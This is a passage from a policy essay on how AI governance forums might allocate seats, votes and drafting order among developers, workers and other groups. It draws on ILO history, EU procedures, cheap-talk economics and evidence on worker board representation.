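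In February 2015 the government members of the Governing Body, who belong to neither side, jointly stated that workers can't fully enjoy freedom of association without a right to strike. This supported the workers on the main question, but the deadlock continued for another eight years. Employers did not need a majority to maintain their position, because the committee could not work normally without their cooperation.

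### The referral to the Court

In July 2023 the leader of the workers' group formally asked the Governing Body to refer the dispute to the Court. The first question in the request was whether Convention 87 protects the right to strike, and the second was whether the experts had the power to determine this and to specify the limits of the right. A draft resolution still included the second question, but it was removed before the vote. On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body referred only the first.

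If all 14 employers opposed the referral and all 14 workers supported it, the workers needed 15 of the 28 government votes. The groups had changed their positions on going to court since the 1930s, when an employers' leader tried and failed to get a ruling on the Soviet delegates. This time the workers asked for a ruling, ten years after the employers had argued that only the Court could interpret a convention.

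One participant urged the Court not to answer, arguing that an opinion would decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent and endanger dialogue between the two groups. The Court replied that employers and workers had already made sustained efforts to settle the matter in other ways, and that the ILO's rules did not require them to exhaust internal procedures first.

On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It reasoned that a strike is an "activity" in the ordinary meaning of the word and that nothing in the convention excludes strikes. A right to strike also fits the treaty's purpose, which is to improve working conditions through freedom of association. Other human rights treaties supported the same reading. The records of the original negotiations were inconclusive. A significant majority of the states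 bound by the convention accepted the experts' reading, but several had challenged it.

The judges said they could give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, including the experts, but did not have to follow them. They declined to bring back the question about the experts' powers because the Governing Body had deliberately removed it. They also left open the content and limits of the right, such as how much notice a union must give or which public employees a government may forbid to strike. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) called the opinion a turning point but most likely not the end of the discussion.

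Keeping the experts separate did not prevent a deadlock. Employers had no votes on the Committee of Experts, so they couldn't stop it from reaching its view, but they could stop the tripartite committee from acting on it. The separation still had some value, because the experts had developed a consistent position over several decades without needing either side's consent, and that position helped confirm the Court's own reading of the treaty. A mixed committee in which employers held a third of the votes might never have adopted it.

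The employers' objection also deserves more respect than their tactics in 2012. Governments, employers and workers had negotiated the convention, and a committee they had not authorised to amend it found in it a right that the text doesn't mention. Four of the 14 judges voted against the Court's answer. An AI forum would face the same objection if its members negotiated a rule requiring "adequate testing" and an expert panel later decided that this meant six weeks of access for outside testers.

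The charter could reduce the danger of deadlock by specifying who interprets the rules and how quickly they must decide. The ILO's constitution named the International Court of Justice, but members took 11 years after the breakdown to refer the dispute to it, and the Court took another two and a half to answer. An AI forum needs a much faster procedure, such as a standing adjudicator who must rule within 60 days. It also needs a fallback for when members can't agree on an agenda. If the ILO's rules had automatically sent forward the experts' most serious cases whenever the groups failed to agree on a list, the employers could not have blocked every other case by objecting to the ones about strikes.

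### Expert panels for AI

The EU AI Act's Scientific Panel has 60 experts, who must be independent of companies that provide AI systems or general-purpose models. The panel can directly alert the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, when it suspects that one poses a serious risk across the EU. Developers and unions don't have to agree on which alerts to discuss, so neither can block one as the employers blocked the ILO's cases.

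The power to block or ignore the experts moves to the Commission, which selects the panel's members and decides whether to act on an alert. If the Commission feared a dispute with a large developer, it could leave an alert unanswered or choose more cautious experts next time. Publishing each alert after a short delay, with the Commission's reasons for acting or not, would make this harder to do quietly. Some details might have to stay secret, since a precise description of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it.

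An Oxford proposal for a UN expert committee on AI would exclude people with ties to industry or governments. This is stricter than the rule for the UN's existing scientific panel, which admits people from companies. The exclusion would make it harder for developers to dismiss the committee's findings as government policy, or for governments to dismiss them as a developer's marketing.

Who qualifies as independent depends on which ties to government or industry are disqualifying. In many countries, most university researchers depend on public money, so a rule against all government funding would exclude much of the field and favour people with private means or foundation grants. A narrower rule could exclude current officials and anyone who takes instructions from a ministry, while allowing competitive research grants. An equivalent rule for industry would be harder to write, because many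 researchers rely on AI companies for access to the companies' models.

The stricter rule also wouldn't settle who chooses the members. If governments vote on the names, they can favour experts who share their views but have no formal tie to them. Scientific academies might nominate candidates instead, with an outside panel checking the candidates' interests, but some academies also depend on their governments. The German method could help with the choice of chair. Two groups of countries that disagree about AI policy could propose a chair jointly or, if they can't agree, take turns proposing one, so that neither group could leave the committee without a chair.

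## Deciding whether the groups work together or in turn

A charter can set every seat and vote and still let one group finish a text before another reads it. In simultaneous participation, all constituencies work together on the same text from the start. In sequential participation, constituencies enter at different stages, and one responds to what another has drafted. Some governments instead give each constituency its own body for advising the decision-maker.

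Developers, unions and consumer groups might advise on a rule for how soon a developer must report a serious incident. If they met together, they would argue about the number of days in front of each other. If they worked in turn, developers might propose 15 days and the other groups would then have a month to comment. If they met separately, a minister would receive three memos and might be the only person to read them all.

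| | Simultaneous | Sequential | Separate tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because the groups must agree on wording | Each stage can have a deadline, but late objections may reopen the text | Quick for each group, but someone must reconcile the advice |
| Candour | Members guard secrets and fallback positions from opponents | Depends on whether early talks are private | Highest, since opponents are absent |
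| Information | Any group can challenge a claim at once | Later groups can correct earlier ones | Only the decision-maker can compare claims |
| First draft | Usually the secretariat or chair | Whoever goes first | The decision-maker |

Control of the first draft often matters more than the other three. Anyone who wants to change a draft must notice the problem, write an alternative and win support for it, while the draft's author only has to wait. A patients' group with one part-time policy officer may review only the first ten pages of a long draft, leaving the rest as written.

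### What models of biased advice show

Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice, in which a decision-maker depends on advisers who know more but want something different. Suppose the right length for a safety test could be anything from zero to ten weeks, all equally likely, and only the developer knows what it is. The regulator wants the test to be the right length, but the developer always wants it to be one week shorter.

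The regulator can't just believe the developer, who would then understate the figure. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the developer can credibly convey only whether the answer is below or above seven weeks. The regulator then sets the middle of that range, 3.5 or 8.5 weeks. If the right answer is exactly seven, the developer wants six, which is equally far from 3.5 and 8.5, so it has no reason to lie about which side of seven the answer falls on. But the regulator misses the right length by almost a week and a half on average.

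*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second adviser, who speaks after hearing the first. Suppose the second adviser is a union that also knows the right length but wants one week more. The regulator follows the developer's report unless the union asks for at least two weeks more than the developer did, in which case it follows the union. If the right length is six weeks and the developer says so, the union wants seven but gains nothing by asking for eight. If the developer claims five, the union can ask for seven and get it, which leaves the developer with one week more than if it had been honest.

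Because of the threat, the developer answers honestly when the answer is eight weeks or less. For longer answers, two extra weeks would exceed the ten-week maximum, so the developer can convey only that the answer is above eight. Even so, the regulator's average error falls to about a tenth of a week.

Krishna and Morgan proved that a single round like this never reveals everything. Adding a second adviser helps if and only if the two lean in opposite directions. Letting the first adviser reply can sometimes reveal everything. On this reasoning, a regulator that has heard a developer learns nothing more from the developer's trade association, but could learn a lot from a union or a consumer group.

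Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, considered advisers who report at the same time on a question with several parts. Suppose the regulator must set both the length of a test and the number of staff who supervise the system after release. The developer wants a shorter test but agrees with the regulator about staffing, and the union wants more staff but agrees about the test. The regulator can ask the developer about staffing and the union about the test, since neither has a reason to lie about that part. Battaglini showed that some version of this works however strong the advisers' biases are, provided the biases don't lie along the same line. Those of industry and workers often do, with one side wanting a stricter package and the other a looser one. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed in 2008 that strong biases can also make the method fail when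 the range of possible answers is limited, as it is here because the length of a test can't be negative.

In Battaglini's model, advisers report "at the same time" in the sense that neither hears the other before reporting. This resembles separate meetings or sealed written submissions more than a shared negotiation, so the theory offers little direct support for putting all the groups in one room.

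Several of its assumptions also fail in a real forum. Both advisers in these models know the truth, whereas developers and workers know different things, so neither can easily catch the other exaggerating. The decision-maker in the models also knows how each adviser leans, but a regulator who expects unions to want strict rules would misjudge a building trades official whose members depend on data centres. Real advisers can also make deals. For example, a developer might promise jobs in return for the union's silence about testing. And forum members often vote on the rule themselves, so they are bargaining as well as advising.

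The most defensible advice is simply that a decision-maker should hear from groups with opposed interests and let each respond to the others' claims.

### The ILO's two discussions

At the ILO, governments, employers and workers negotiate a new convention in the same committee, usually over two annual Conferences. Before they meet, the Governing Body chooses the subject, and the secretariat surveys national law, sends out a questionnaire and proposes conclusions for the first discussion. After that discussion, the secretariat writes a full draft, collects comments and revises it. The committee then negotiates the final text at the next Conference.

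The ILO's convention on platform work took more than three years. The Governing Body put it on the agenda in March 2023, and the questionnaire followed in January 2024, according to the ILO's *Realizing Decent Work in the Platform Economy*. CICOPA's *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making?* (2025) reported that the first discussion, in June 2025, lasted 26 sittings, with 140 government, 90 employer and 220 worker representatives. CICOPA represents industrial and service cooperatives, which took part as observers.

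Much of that first session was about whether the new rules should be binding. Employers wanted the ILO to guide national laws rather than dictate them. Some governments, including those of India, Switzerland and the United States, joined them in opposing binding standards, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO commits to global standards on Gig work* (2025). Representatives voted 1,480 to 1,064 for a binding convention accompanied by a non-binding recommendation. These must be weighted votes, since only about 450 representatives took part. The 58% majority would probably not have been enough if the committee had started from a draft recommendation, because turning one into a convention takes two-thirds.

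The committee also agreed on definitions, the scope of the standards and one provision about automated systems. It ran out of time for nearly everything else, including pay, safety and the closing of workers' accounts.

The year between the discussions gave employers another chance to shape the text. They had lost on its legal form but welcomed the prospect of a convention limited to principles, according to the World Employment Confederation's *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025). Respondents to the secretariat's August 2025 draft asked for a shorter, more flexible text. The secretariat's revised draft of March 2026 moved some detail from the convention to the recommendation. One of the passages moved would have barred platforms from processing data about workers' private conversations and union membership. The draft recommendation also covered limits on working hours and a worker's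 freedom to decline a task without retaliation.

In June 2026 the committee ran out of time again. Human Rights Watch reported that it finished the convention but not the recommendation. In March, moving a clause from the convention to the recommendation had seemed like a way to keep the text tidy, but it meant the clause would not be adopted that year. A forum that splits its work into a short binding text and a longer guide should expect the same risk, and could refuse to adopt the binding text until the guide is ready.

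### What joint negotiation produced

Accounts from both sides describe hard bargaining. In Chambers' *Shaping the future of work*, a lawyer who supported the British employers' delegation recalled hundreds of people amending wording on big screens late at night. Employers also lobbied their own governments outside the committee, so workers couldn't answer some of their arguments even though the two groups negotiated together. *Victory! A Convention to protect platform workers has just been adopted!* (2026), from INSPIR, a network that campaigns for social protection, complained of arguments that platforms run by algorithms should not have to respect workers' fundamental rights in full.

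Each side got something it had fought for. The convention extends to self-employed workers some protections that earlier conventions had limited to employees, such as those on safety and losing access to work. Employers kept a distinction on pay, so governments must ensure at least the minimum wage for platform workers who are employees but need only consider doing so for the rest. INSPIR thought the text was also too vague about social security for the self-employed, who make up most of the platform workforce.

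The wording leaves other disagreements unresolved. Governments must classify workers correctly, "guided mainly by the facts" of how they work and are paid, "among other elements". De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' group during the talks, reads this in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) as leaving room for laws that presume a worker is an employee. The Nation reported that employers instead stress each country's freedom to decide who counts as an employee. Both readings are possible, which is probably why both sides could accept the sentence, and national courts will have to choose between them.

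A clause like that may be an acceptable compromise in a labour treaty, which countries apply over decades, but it would be more dangerous in a rule on frontier models. If developers and unions agreed on "adequate testing where appropriate", both could be satisfied with the wording, and a developer could then release a model after two days of tests.

### Five days on AI in factories

The ILO can also move much faster when it writes advice instead of law. In April 2026 it held its first negotiation on AI in manufacturing, an industry with almost 500 million workers. Any interested government could send a representative. Employers and workers had eight representatives each, and everyone was to receive the secretariat's report five weeks beforehand, according to the ILO's *Technical meeting on challenges and opportunities for promoting decent work* (2026). After five days the three groups adopted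 joint conclusions.

The union and employer sides described different gains from the same text. IndustriALL, the global union federation that had proposed the meeting, valued a passage stating that workers must be informed and consulted in good time when employers introduce AI systems likely to affect them (*ILO puts decent work at the centre of AI in manufacturing*, 2026). The Cyprus employers' federation drew attention to productivity, skills and help for small firms (KiprInform, *Oev joins ILO technical committee on artificial intelligence in manufacturing*, 2026).

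The conclusions were agreed quickly largely because they are not binding. An employer who dislikes a recommendation can accept it and wait to see whether anyone turns it into a rule. The conclusions were still useful to the unions, because they commit the ILO's secretariat to do more research on AI in factories and to collect examples of collective agreements. The negotiation took five days, but circulating the text required permission from the Governing Body in November, seven months later.

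### Whether negotiating first saves time later

Supporters of joint drafting often argue that slow talks are worth the time, because groups that wrote a rule together won't fight it afterwards. American agencies have tested this through negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency brings the affected groups together to agree on a draft before it publishes a proposal for public comment. Congress endorsed the method in a 1990 law, largely because it hoped for quicker rules and fewer lawsuits.

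*Assessing Consensus* (1997), by Cary Coglianese, a scholar of law and regulation, tested whether negotiating rules saves time and reduces court challenges. It compared rules that the Environmental Protection Agency had negotiated with the agency's other significant rules. The negotiated rules took a little under three years on average, only about three months less than the others. Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules in court, compared with roughly a quarter of the agency's significant rules overall.

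Twelve rules are a small sample, and the agency did not choose them at random. Under the 1990 law, agencies are supposed to negotiate when there are few interests and a good chance of agreement, so the results should have looked better than they did. Philip Harter, who helped invent the method, replied that Coglianese had counted proceedings that were not true negotiations and had treated minor lawsuits like serious ones. Those objections could reduce the gap in lawsuits, but they aren't good evidence that negotiation prevents lawsuits.

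One reason may be that a negotiation creates more to dispute, such as who had a seat and whether the agency kept to the agreement. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin found in 2000 that people who took part in negotiated rules were nevertheless more satisfied, and thought they had learned more, than people who had commented on ordinary rules. A forum can reasonably choose joint drafting for that reason, but it shouldn't promise a legislature that the method will save time.

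### The EU asks employers and unions first

The European Union consults employers and unions before other groups on social policy. Under Article 154 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission must consult both before it proposes a law in this area. It first asks about the possible direction of EU action. If it still thinks action is advisable, it consults them again on the content of the proposal. The general public, the European Parliament and national governments have their main chance to influence the proposal afterwards.

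Employers and unions can also take over the drafting. If they tell the Commission they want to negotiate, they have nine months to reach an agreement, or longer if both sides and the Commission agree to extend. Under Article 155, they can then ask for the agreement to become EU law. The Commission proposes it to the Council, where national governments decide, and Parliament is only kept informed. Employers and unions wrote the EU's rules on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts this way in the 1990s.

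This gives two constituencies a lot of power, and consumers have no equivalent right. The Commission can check that power by declining to propose an agreement, even when both sides have asked, as the EU's highest court confirmed in 2021. If an AI forum copied the procedure, developers and workers could settle a testing rule between them before patients had seen it.

The procedure also depends on what each side expects if talks fail. Unions have little leverage unless employers fear the law the Commission would write without them. The Commission opened its first consultation on platform work in February 2021 and its second in June. Employers and unions did not negotiate an agreement, so the Commission published its own proposal that December.

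The resulting directive became law in October 2024, three years and eight months after the first consultation. The ILO took three years and three months from choosing the subject to adopting its convention. Neither approach was quick, and disagreements between national governments caused much of the EU's delay. The EU text is firmer on one central point, since it requires every member state to create a legal presumption of employment that platforms can rebut. But this probably has more to do with the power of Parliament and the Council to pass binding law by majority than with the order in which the groups were heard.

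### Writing the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on the drafts. The first meeting was in September 2024, three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code came out in July 2025, about two months after its legal deadline.

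Formally, all the groups responded to the same drafts, but developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The workshops had a practical justification. The code would achieve little if no developer was able to follow it or willing to sign it, and a company may describe its safeguards more freely when its critics are absent.

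Whether to meet in private is a separate decision from the order in which groups are consulted. A chair could hear confidential test results in private, then publish a summary of what the developers asked for and give the other groups two weeks to respond. This would keep the results confidential and still allow the correction that Krishna and Morgan's model relies on. Without such a summary, a civil society group that sees a safeguard weakened between two drafts can't tell whether the chair heard a sound technical argument or just a complaint about cost.

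The developers' special access continued after the drafting. Companies that signed the code joined a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, where they discuss how to apply it. The AI Act's broader advisory forum, which has places for civil society, had not started work when the chairs finished the code. A vague commitment can change a good deal when it is applied, so a group that helped with the drafts but has no place in the taskforce may lose what it won earlier. For a critic, who attends after adoption is therefore as important as who commented on the drafts.

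### Early participants stay over-represented

Evidence from other private standards suggests that a head start can last. *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven, 2022) examined 7,945 public comments on eight standards for products such as farmed trout, cotton and jewellery. Two research assistants classified each comment by sender and request, then compared it with the next version of the standard. Companies and their associations sent two-thirds of the comments whose authors could be identified.

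Only 7.8% of all comments matched a change in the text. The success rate depended heavily on what they asked for.

| Aim of the comment | Share followed by a matching change |
|---|---|
| Weaken the standard | 28.4% |
| Clarify it | 14.2% |
| Strengthen it | 8.1% |
| Adapt it to a region | 4.6% |

Matching changes followed 240 requests to weaken a standard and only 42 requests to strengthen one. Companies' comments were no more successful than other people's, and were less successful after allowing for other factors, except when they asked for weaker rules. Small firms did somewhat better than average, mainly with requests to weaken or clarify.

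In a follow-up paper, *A comparison of stakeholder engagement practices in voluntary sustainability standards*, van der Ven (2024) examined whether it matters who founded a standard. Industry-sponsored schemes attracted more industry comments than schemes founded jointly with campaign groups. But in both types, the groups involved in the early design, which he calls "legacy stakeholders", sent a disproportionate share of later comments.

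This doesn't prove that an early invitation causes later dominance. The groups that care most about a standard probably turn up first and keep turning up, whatever the organisers do. Sending more comments also didn't make any single comment more likely to succeed. The data are skewed towards one consultation on farming, which produced 6,844 of the comments, and 40% of all comments were anonymous. The data also leave out private conversations before the first draft, where early participants may have had the most influence.

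Even with these limits, the finding is a warning for any forum that plans to start with developers and add the public later. The latecomers would have to work with a text and vocabulary that others had chosen, and face opponents who already knew the staff. Sillari (2018), in *Behavioural Insights in Consultation Design*, cites a related OECD warning that people consulted after the real decision are less likely to take part next time. A forum could then mistake a lack of public comments for a lack of interest.

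Van der Ven suggests remedies that include a duty to balance participation, a public record of who commented for which group, and open discussions about a standard's goals. Open discussions would help people who know what an AI system did to them but can't rewrite the clauses of a standard. These discussions would need to happen before drafting begins.

### Canada's separate councils

By October 2026 the Canadian government had at least four advisory councils on AI. One gives the minister technical advice, one deals with culture, one deals with labour, and the newest advises Prime Minister Mark Carney on policy across the government. The labour council is mostly unions, including those for nurses, teachers, public employees and building workers, according to AM800 CKLW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI* (2026). It first met on 5 October.

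Workers benefit from their own council because nurses and electricians can find out where they disagree without developers watching, and no company can outvote them. The council's first meeting covered skills training, workers' rights and support for people who change jobs.

The prime minister's council was given the question of how to make AI safer. The eight members named in the press report include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a venture capitalist, a former banker and an adviser at the consultancy McKinsey, but no union official. A nurse who has watched colleagues accept a wrong AI diagnosis has evidence about safety, but under this division she would bring it to a meeting about jobs. The two bodies also have different access to power. The artificial intelligence minister met the labour council, while Carney himself intends to help set the agenda of the prime minister's council.

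When groups meet separately, a constituency can hold every seat in a body that has little influence on the decision it cares about. Counting Canada's union seats across all four councils would make labour look well represented. A better check is to take one decision, such as a testing requirement for frontier models, and ask which councils advised on it and whether they saw each other's advice.

Australia has a joint forum of government, employers and unions for questions of AI and work. Singapore has a similar body, the Tripartite Jobs Council, which was set up in April 2026 and brings together the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), the national employers' federation and the labour ministry (del Rosario, 2026, *No worker left behind in AI transition, NTUC tells ILO conference*). The labour minister told the ILO that the council would ensure consultation on how companies design and deploy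 AI, which goes further than retraining people afterwards.

It is too early to know whether employers will share such plans before buying the system. Singapore's unions also have long-standing ties to the governing party, so easy agreement there may not carry over to countries where the two sides trust each other less. Singapore has a separate National AI Council, which the prime minister chairs. A joint body on jobs does not by itself give workers a say in general AI policy, any more than Canada's labour council does.

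### Conditions that favour each model

Joint drafting works best when each group could later obstruct the rule and has enough staff to follow a long negotiation. Incident reporting is a good candidate because developers must file the reports, employees must feel safe raising problems, and the public must be able to trust the results. The subject should be narrow enough for the groups to finish. Someone neutral should write the first draft, and the parts that matter most to the weakest group should come early on the agenda, since the last items may never be discussed.

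Working in turn suits a subject on which one group holds most of the facts, such as how a developer tests for dangerous biological knowledge. The developer can explain its methods first, but independent experts could draft the rule. The other groups could then respond, with enough time and money to hire someone who understands the tests. If the developer gets another private hearing after that, the others should get a chance to reply too. Taking turns is also better in an emergency. A regulator may need to restrict a model within days on the advice of a few experts, and can let the full forum review the decision a month later, provided that the restriction expires unless someone renews it.

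Separate meetings are most useful where people would keep quiet in front of an opponent. Employees of a developer may not describe a concealed failure while their managers are listening, and rival companies may not disclose a security flaw to each other. Small groups may also need time alone to agree on a position before they face a well-staffed trade association. Each group should receive the same papers and report to the same decision-maker. The decision-maker should publish the groups' advice, with confidential details removed, before deciding.

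A forum can switch between separate and joint work as a rule develops. Workers and public-interest groups could first meet separately to list the harms they want the rule to prevent, while developers brief the drafters on what they can measure. All the groups could then negotiate a single text and later oversee how it is applied, rather than leaving oversight to the companies that signed it.

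## Judging whether worker seats change outcomes

Rules about seats, votes and the order of work are worth arguing over only if they change what a forum decides. The best evidence comes from companies, because some laws have given workers seats at some companies but not at similar ones.

### Three levels of worker seats in Germany

Large German companies have two boards. An executive board runs the business, while a supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives, sets their pay, and approves major decisions such as large investments. Workers elect part of the supervisory board, and their share of the seats depends mainly on the company's size and industry.

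| Level | Companies | Example board | What workers need if the owners' side opposes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 501 to 2,000 employees, and most smaller stock corporations founded before August 1994 | 3 of 9 seats | Two of the six shareholder members |
| Near-parity | More than 2,000 employees | 6 of 12 seats | One of the six shareholder members |
| Full parity | Coal, steel and mining, above 1,000 employees | 5 of 11 seats | The neutral member |

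Under near-parity, workers have less power than their number of seats suggests. A shareholder representative usually chairs the board and has a second vote to break ties. At least one of the workers' seats goes to a senior manager, who may side with the owners. In coal and steel, a neutral member breaks ties between the two sides, much as the chair does on Germany's minimum wage commission.

### What a third of the seats did for wages and investment

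Until 1994, German stock corporations of any size had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The governing parties wanted to drop this rule for all companies with 500 employees or fewer. The opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. In a last-minute compromise, existing companies kept their worker seats, and those incorporated from 10 August 1994 had none unless they grew past 500 employees. Older companies could not escape the rule by re-incorporating as new stock corporations.

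A company registered in July 1994 therefore had a different board from one registered that September, for reasons unrelated to how either was run. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) used this difference to compare 229 stock corporations incorporated within two years of the cutoff, following them until 2014. As a check, they made the same comparison among more than 12,000 limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. The law clearly changed the boards. Among small listed companies, workers held about 30% of the seats in the older group and 3% in the newer one.

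After allowing for who worked there, companies with worker seats paid wages 0.4% to 1.1% higher than companies without them in the main comparisons, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out a gain of more than about 4%. Workers also didn't get a larger share of the extra value that more productive companies created.

Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker seats had 56% to 80% more fixed capital per worker, depending on the comparison. Economists had long warned that worker directors would instead deter investment, because owners would expect workers to take the returns. The study's estimates are imprecise, and the margin of error around the largest runs from about 5% more capital to three times as much. The study is therefore good evidence that giving workers a third of the seats doesn't drive investment away, but weaker evidence that it attracts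 much more.

Wages likely stayed flat in part because the owners kept two-thirds of the votes and could pass anything without the workers. A minority may still get its way on matters the majority cares little about, but owners care about wages. Supervisory boards also don't set wages directly. The result would probably be similar in an AI forum that gives workers a third of the votes and decides by simple majority. Workers would make more progress on reporting forms than on whether a developer may release a model. A higher passing threshold could change that by giving them a veto.

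### Equal seats and share prices

Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and The Firm*, compared companies where workers held half the supervisory board seats with companies where they held a third. The companies with equal representation traded at a 31% discount and had more employees. Their shareholders seem to have responded by tying supervisory board members' pay to performance and making the company borrow more, which commits cash to lenders before workers can claim it.

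An earlier version, *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2000), put the discount at 26%. It used 902 yearly observations of Germany's largest listed non-financial companies from 1989 to 1993 and compared each company's market value with its book value.

This result and the finding that worker seats have little effect on wages and don't deter investment could both be right, though they seem at first to contradict each other. The companies in the 1994 comparison typically had around 50 full-time employees, while Gorton and Schmid studied some of the largest in the country. The two studies also examined different changes in power. On the example boards above, workers with a third of the seats must win over two shareholder members, but with half they need only one. A lower share price is also a loss to owners, but it could mean that workers received more of the company's income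 or kept their jobs through a slump.

The share price result is the less reliable of the two. Equal representation starts at 2,000 employees, so companies that have it are almost always larger. Gorton and Schmid controlled flexibly for size, but they had no cutoff date that separated otherwise similar companies. Large companies could differ from medium-sized ones in ways that investors noticed but the data did not capture. Their sample also covers German reunification, an unusual time to be deciding whether to keep staff or move production east.

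Later research is more favourable to worker seats. *How Corporate Governance Codetermination Works in Practice*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that studies from the past 15 years almost uniformly find positive effects on productivity, profitability or market value. In *Economic Democracy at Work*, Scarpino compared German companies in 2023 and 2024 where workers held none, a third or half of the board seats. Worker representation was associated with a higher share of income for labour and slightly more investment, but these associations may partly reflect the kinds of company that have worker seats.

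Evidence on full parity is even more limited. Jäger and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar, which found that wages rose about 6% after coal and steel companies adopted parity in 1951. But the study used industry-wide averages, and Gorton and Schmid note that Svejnar's later work found that wages rose in steel but not in coal mining. If parity alone had raised wages, they should have risen in both industries.

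### Seats without votes in Finland

In 1991 Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Each company could negotiate the form with its workers. If they couldn't agree, workers could claim 20% of the seats on a board or management body of the company's choosing. Most worker representatives joined the management team, and fewer than 2% of companies in a 1992 survey let them vote there.

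Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies above and below 150 employees, before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7% in the companies it covered, with a standard error of three percentage points. The share of workers who lost their jobs involuntarily each year fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Pay may have risen slightly, and the number of workers who chose to leave did not clearly change.

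Representatives had almost no formal power over layoffs, so the fall probably came from better information. Managers who explained the accounts early could hear alternatives to dismissals, and workers had more reason to believe those managers when they said money was short. But one representative interviewed for the study said "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". Of 111 representatives who answered a 2020 survey, fewer than one in five thought they could affect wages, and almost none thought they could affect strategy.

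The timing calls for some caution because Finland was in a deep recession, with unemployment rising from 3.5% to about 16.5%, which may have affected large companies differently from small ones. Harju and colleagues found similar trends in both groups before the law and allowed for differences between industries. They also found that a 2008 law extending shop-floor representation to smaller companies had more limited effects, so worker representation doesn't always change much.

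The Finnish result is a reason to take non-voting seats on an AI forum seriously when they give workers early access to plans. A worker who hears about a rushed release two months ahead may achieve more than one who votes on a finished text. Non-voting seats would be much less useful in a forum that shares nothing until the final draft.

### Safety committees and injuries

Joint workplace safety committees are the closest company equivalent to an AI safety forum, since managers and workers meet there to prevent harm rather than to divide income. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly et al., 1995) uses data on 432 manufacturing sites from a 1990 survey of British workplaces to examine whether it matters who chooses the worker members. The analysis controls for size, industry, region and the make-up of the workforce.

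Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to reproduce the results from the same survey. The table gives both sets of estimates for committees that dealt only with health and safety.

| Who chose the worker members | Injuries per 1,000 employees, 1995 estimate | Injuries per 1,000 employees, 2004 replication |
|---|---|---|
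| Unions chose all | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Unions chose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Unions chose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| No consultation with workers | 10.6 | 5.1 |

The 1995 figures became famous because they implied that a committee whose worker members were all appointed by unions cut injuries by more than half. British safety authorities cited them in policy documents, and *The Union Effect*, published by the TUC, Britain's union federation, cited them too. But committees where unions appointed none of the worker members did almost as well, and did better than those where unions appointed some. Even taken at face value, the study doesn't show that more union seats mean fewer injuries.

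Most of the benefit disappeared in the replication, and none of the three committee types differed reliably from having no consultation. Nichols and colleagues blamed the original method, which used 42 variables to explain injuries at just over 400 sites. Some categories contained only a dozen workplaces, so small differences in how a researcher sorted them could change the result. When they merged every form of worker representation into one group, the estimated rate was 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees, compared with 3.4 where managers decided alone. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

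Injury rates may also affect whether a workplace has a safety committee, since workers in dangerous factories have more reason to join a union and demand one. This can make committees look harmful. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, concluded from a 1998 survey that unions gravitate to accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there, though the reduction did not grow steadily with union presence. Active representatives may also persuade people to report injuries that would otherwise go unrecorded.

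Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for reverse causation in the 1998 data. Their simple comparison showed almost no difference in injury rates between sites with and without worker representation. After the correction, they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 employees with joint arrangements and 36 without. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because both estimates are well above the average rate of 16 recorded in manufacturing that year.

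Three years later, the same researchers reanalysed the original data using better statistical methods. In *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety*, Tasiran, Nichols and Walters (2007) concluded that committees with union input were preferable to those without, and that having worker representatives was preferable to having none. This partly restores the case for letting unions choose members, but the evidence that managers should not handle safety alone is still stronger than the evidence for any particular number of union seats.

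### Tenure, staff and discipline

More votes don't always give a group more influence. Governments hold half the votes in the ILO's Governing Body, yet many delegates told Louis that governments have less influence in negotiations than employers and workers do. They blamed this partly on turnover, since officials move on and countries rotate through the seats, and partly on divisions between regions.

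Employer and worker members stay much longer. They spend several weeks a year in Geneva, so newcomers to the annual Conference rely on them for advice. If an AI forum replaced its worker members every year, beginners would always be negotiating with company lawyers who remembered the last three drafts.

The most influential delegates tend to be the chairs and secretaries of their groups. They can draw on the international union and employer confederations, and on two bureaus in the ILO's secretariat, one for workers and one for employers. Some former delegates later work in those bureaus. Delegates often described the organisation to Louis as "quadripartite", counting the secretariat as a fourth party because it prepares negotiations and is always present.

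Discipline also helps a group gain influence. About 30 industrialised countries formed a group in 1978 that has no official status but meets almost every day during the Conference and often speaks through one person. A Canadian official said that the secretariat listens when this group has something to say. The group's influence may also come from money, since its members include the ILO's main funders and the United States alone pays 22% of the regular budget. The workers' group is a better example of what discipline can do, because it has influence but does not fund the ILO.

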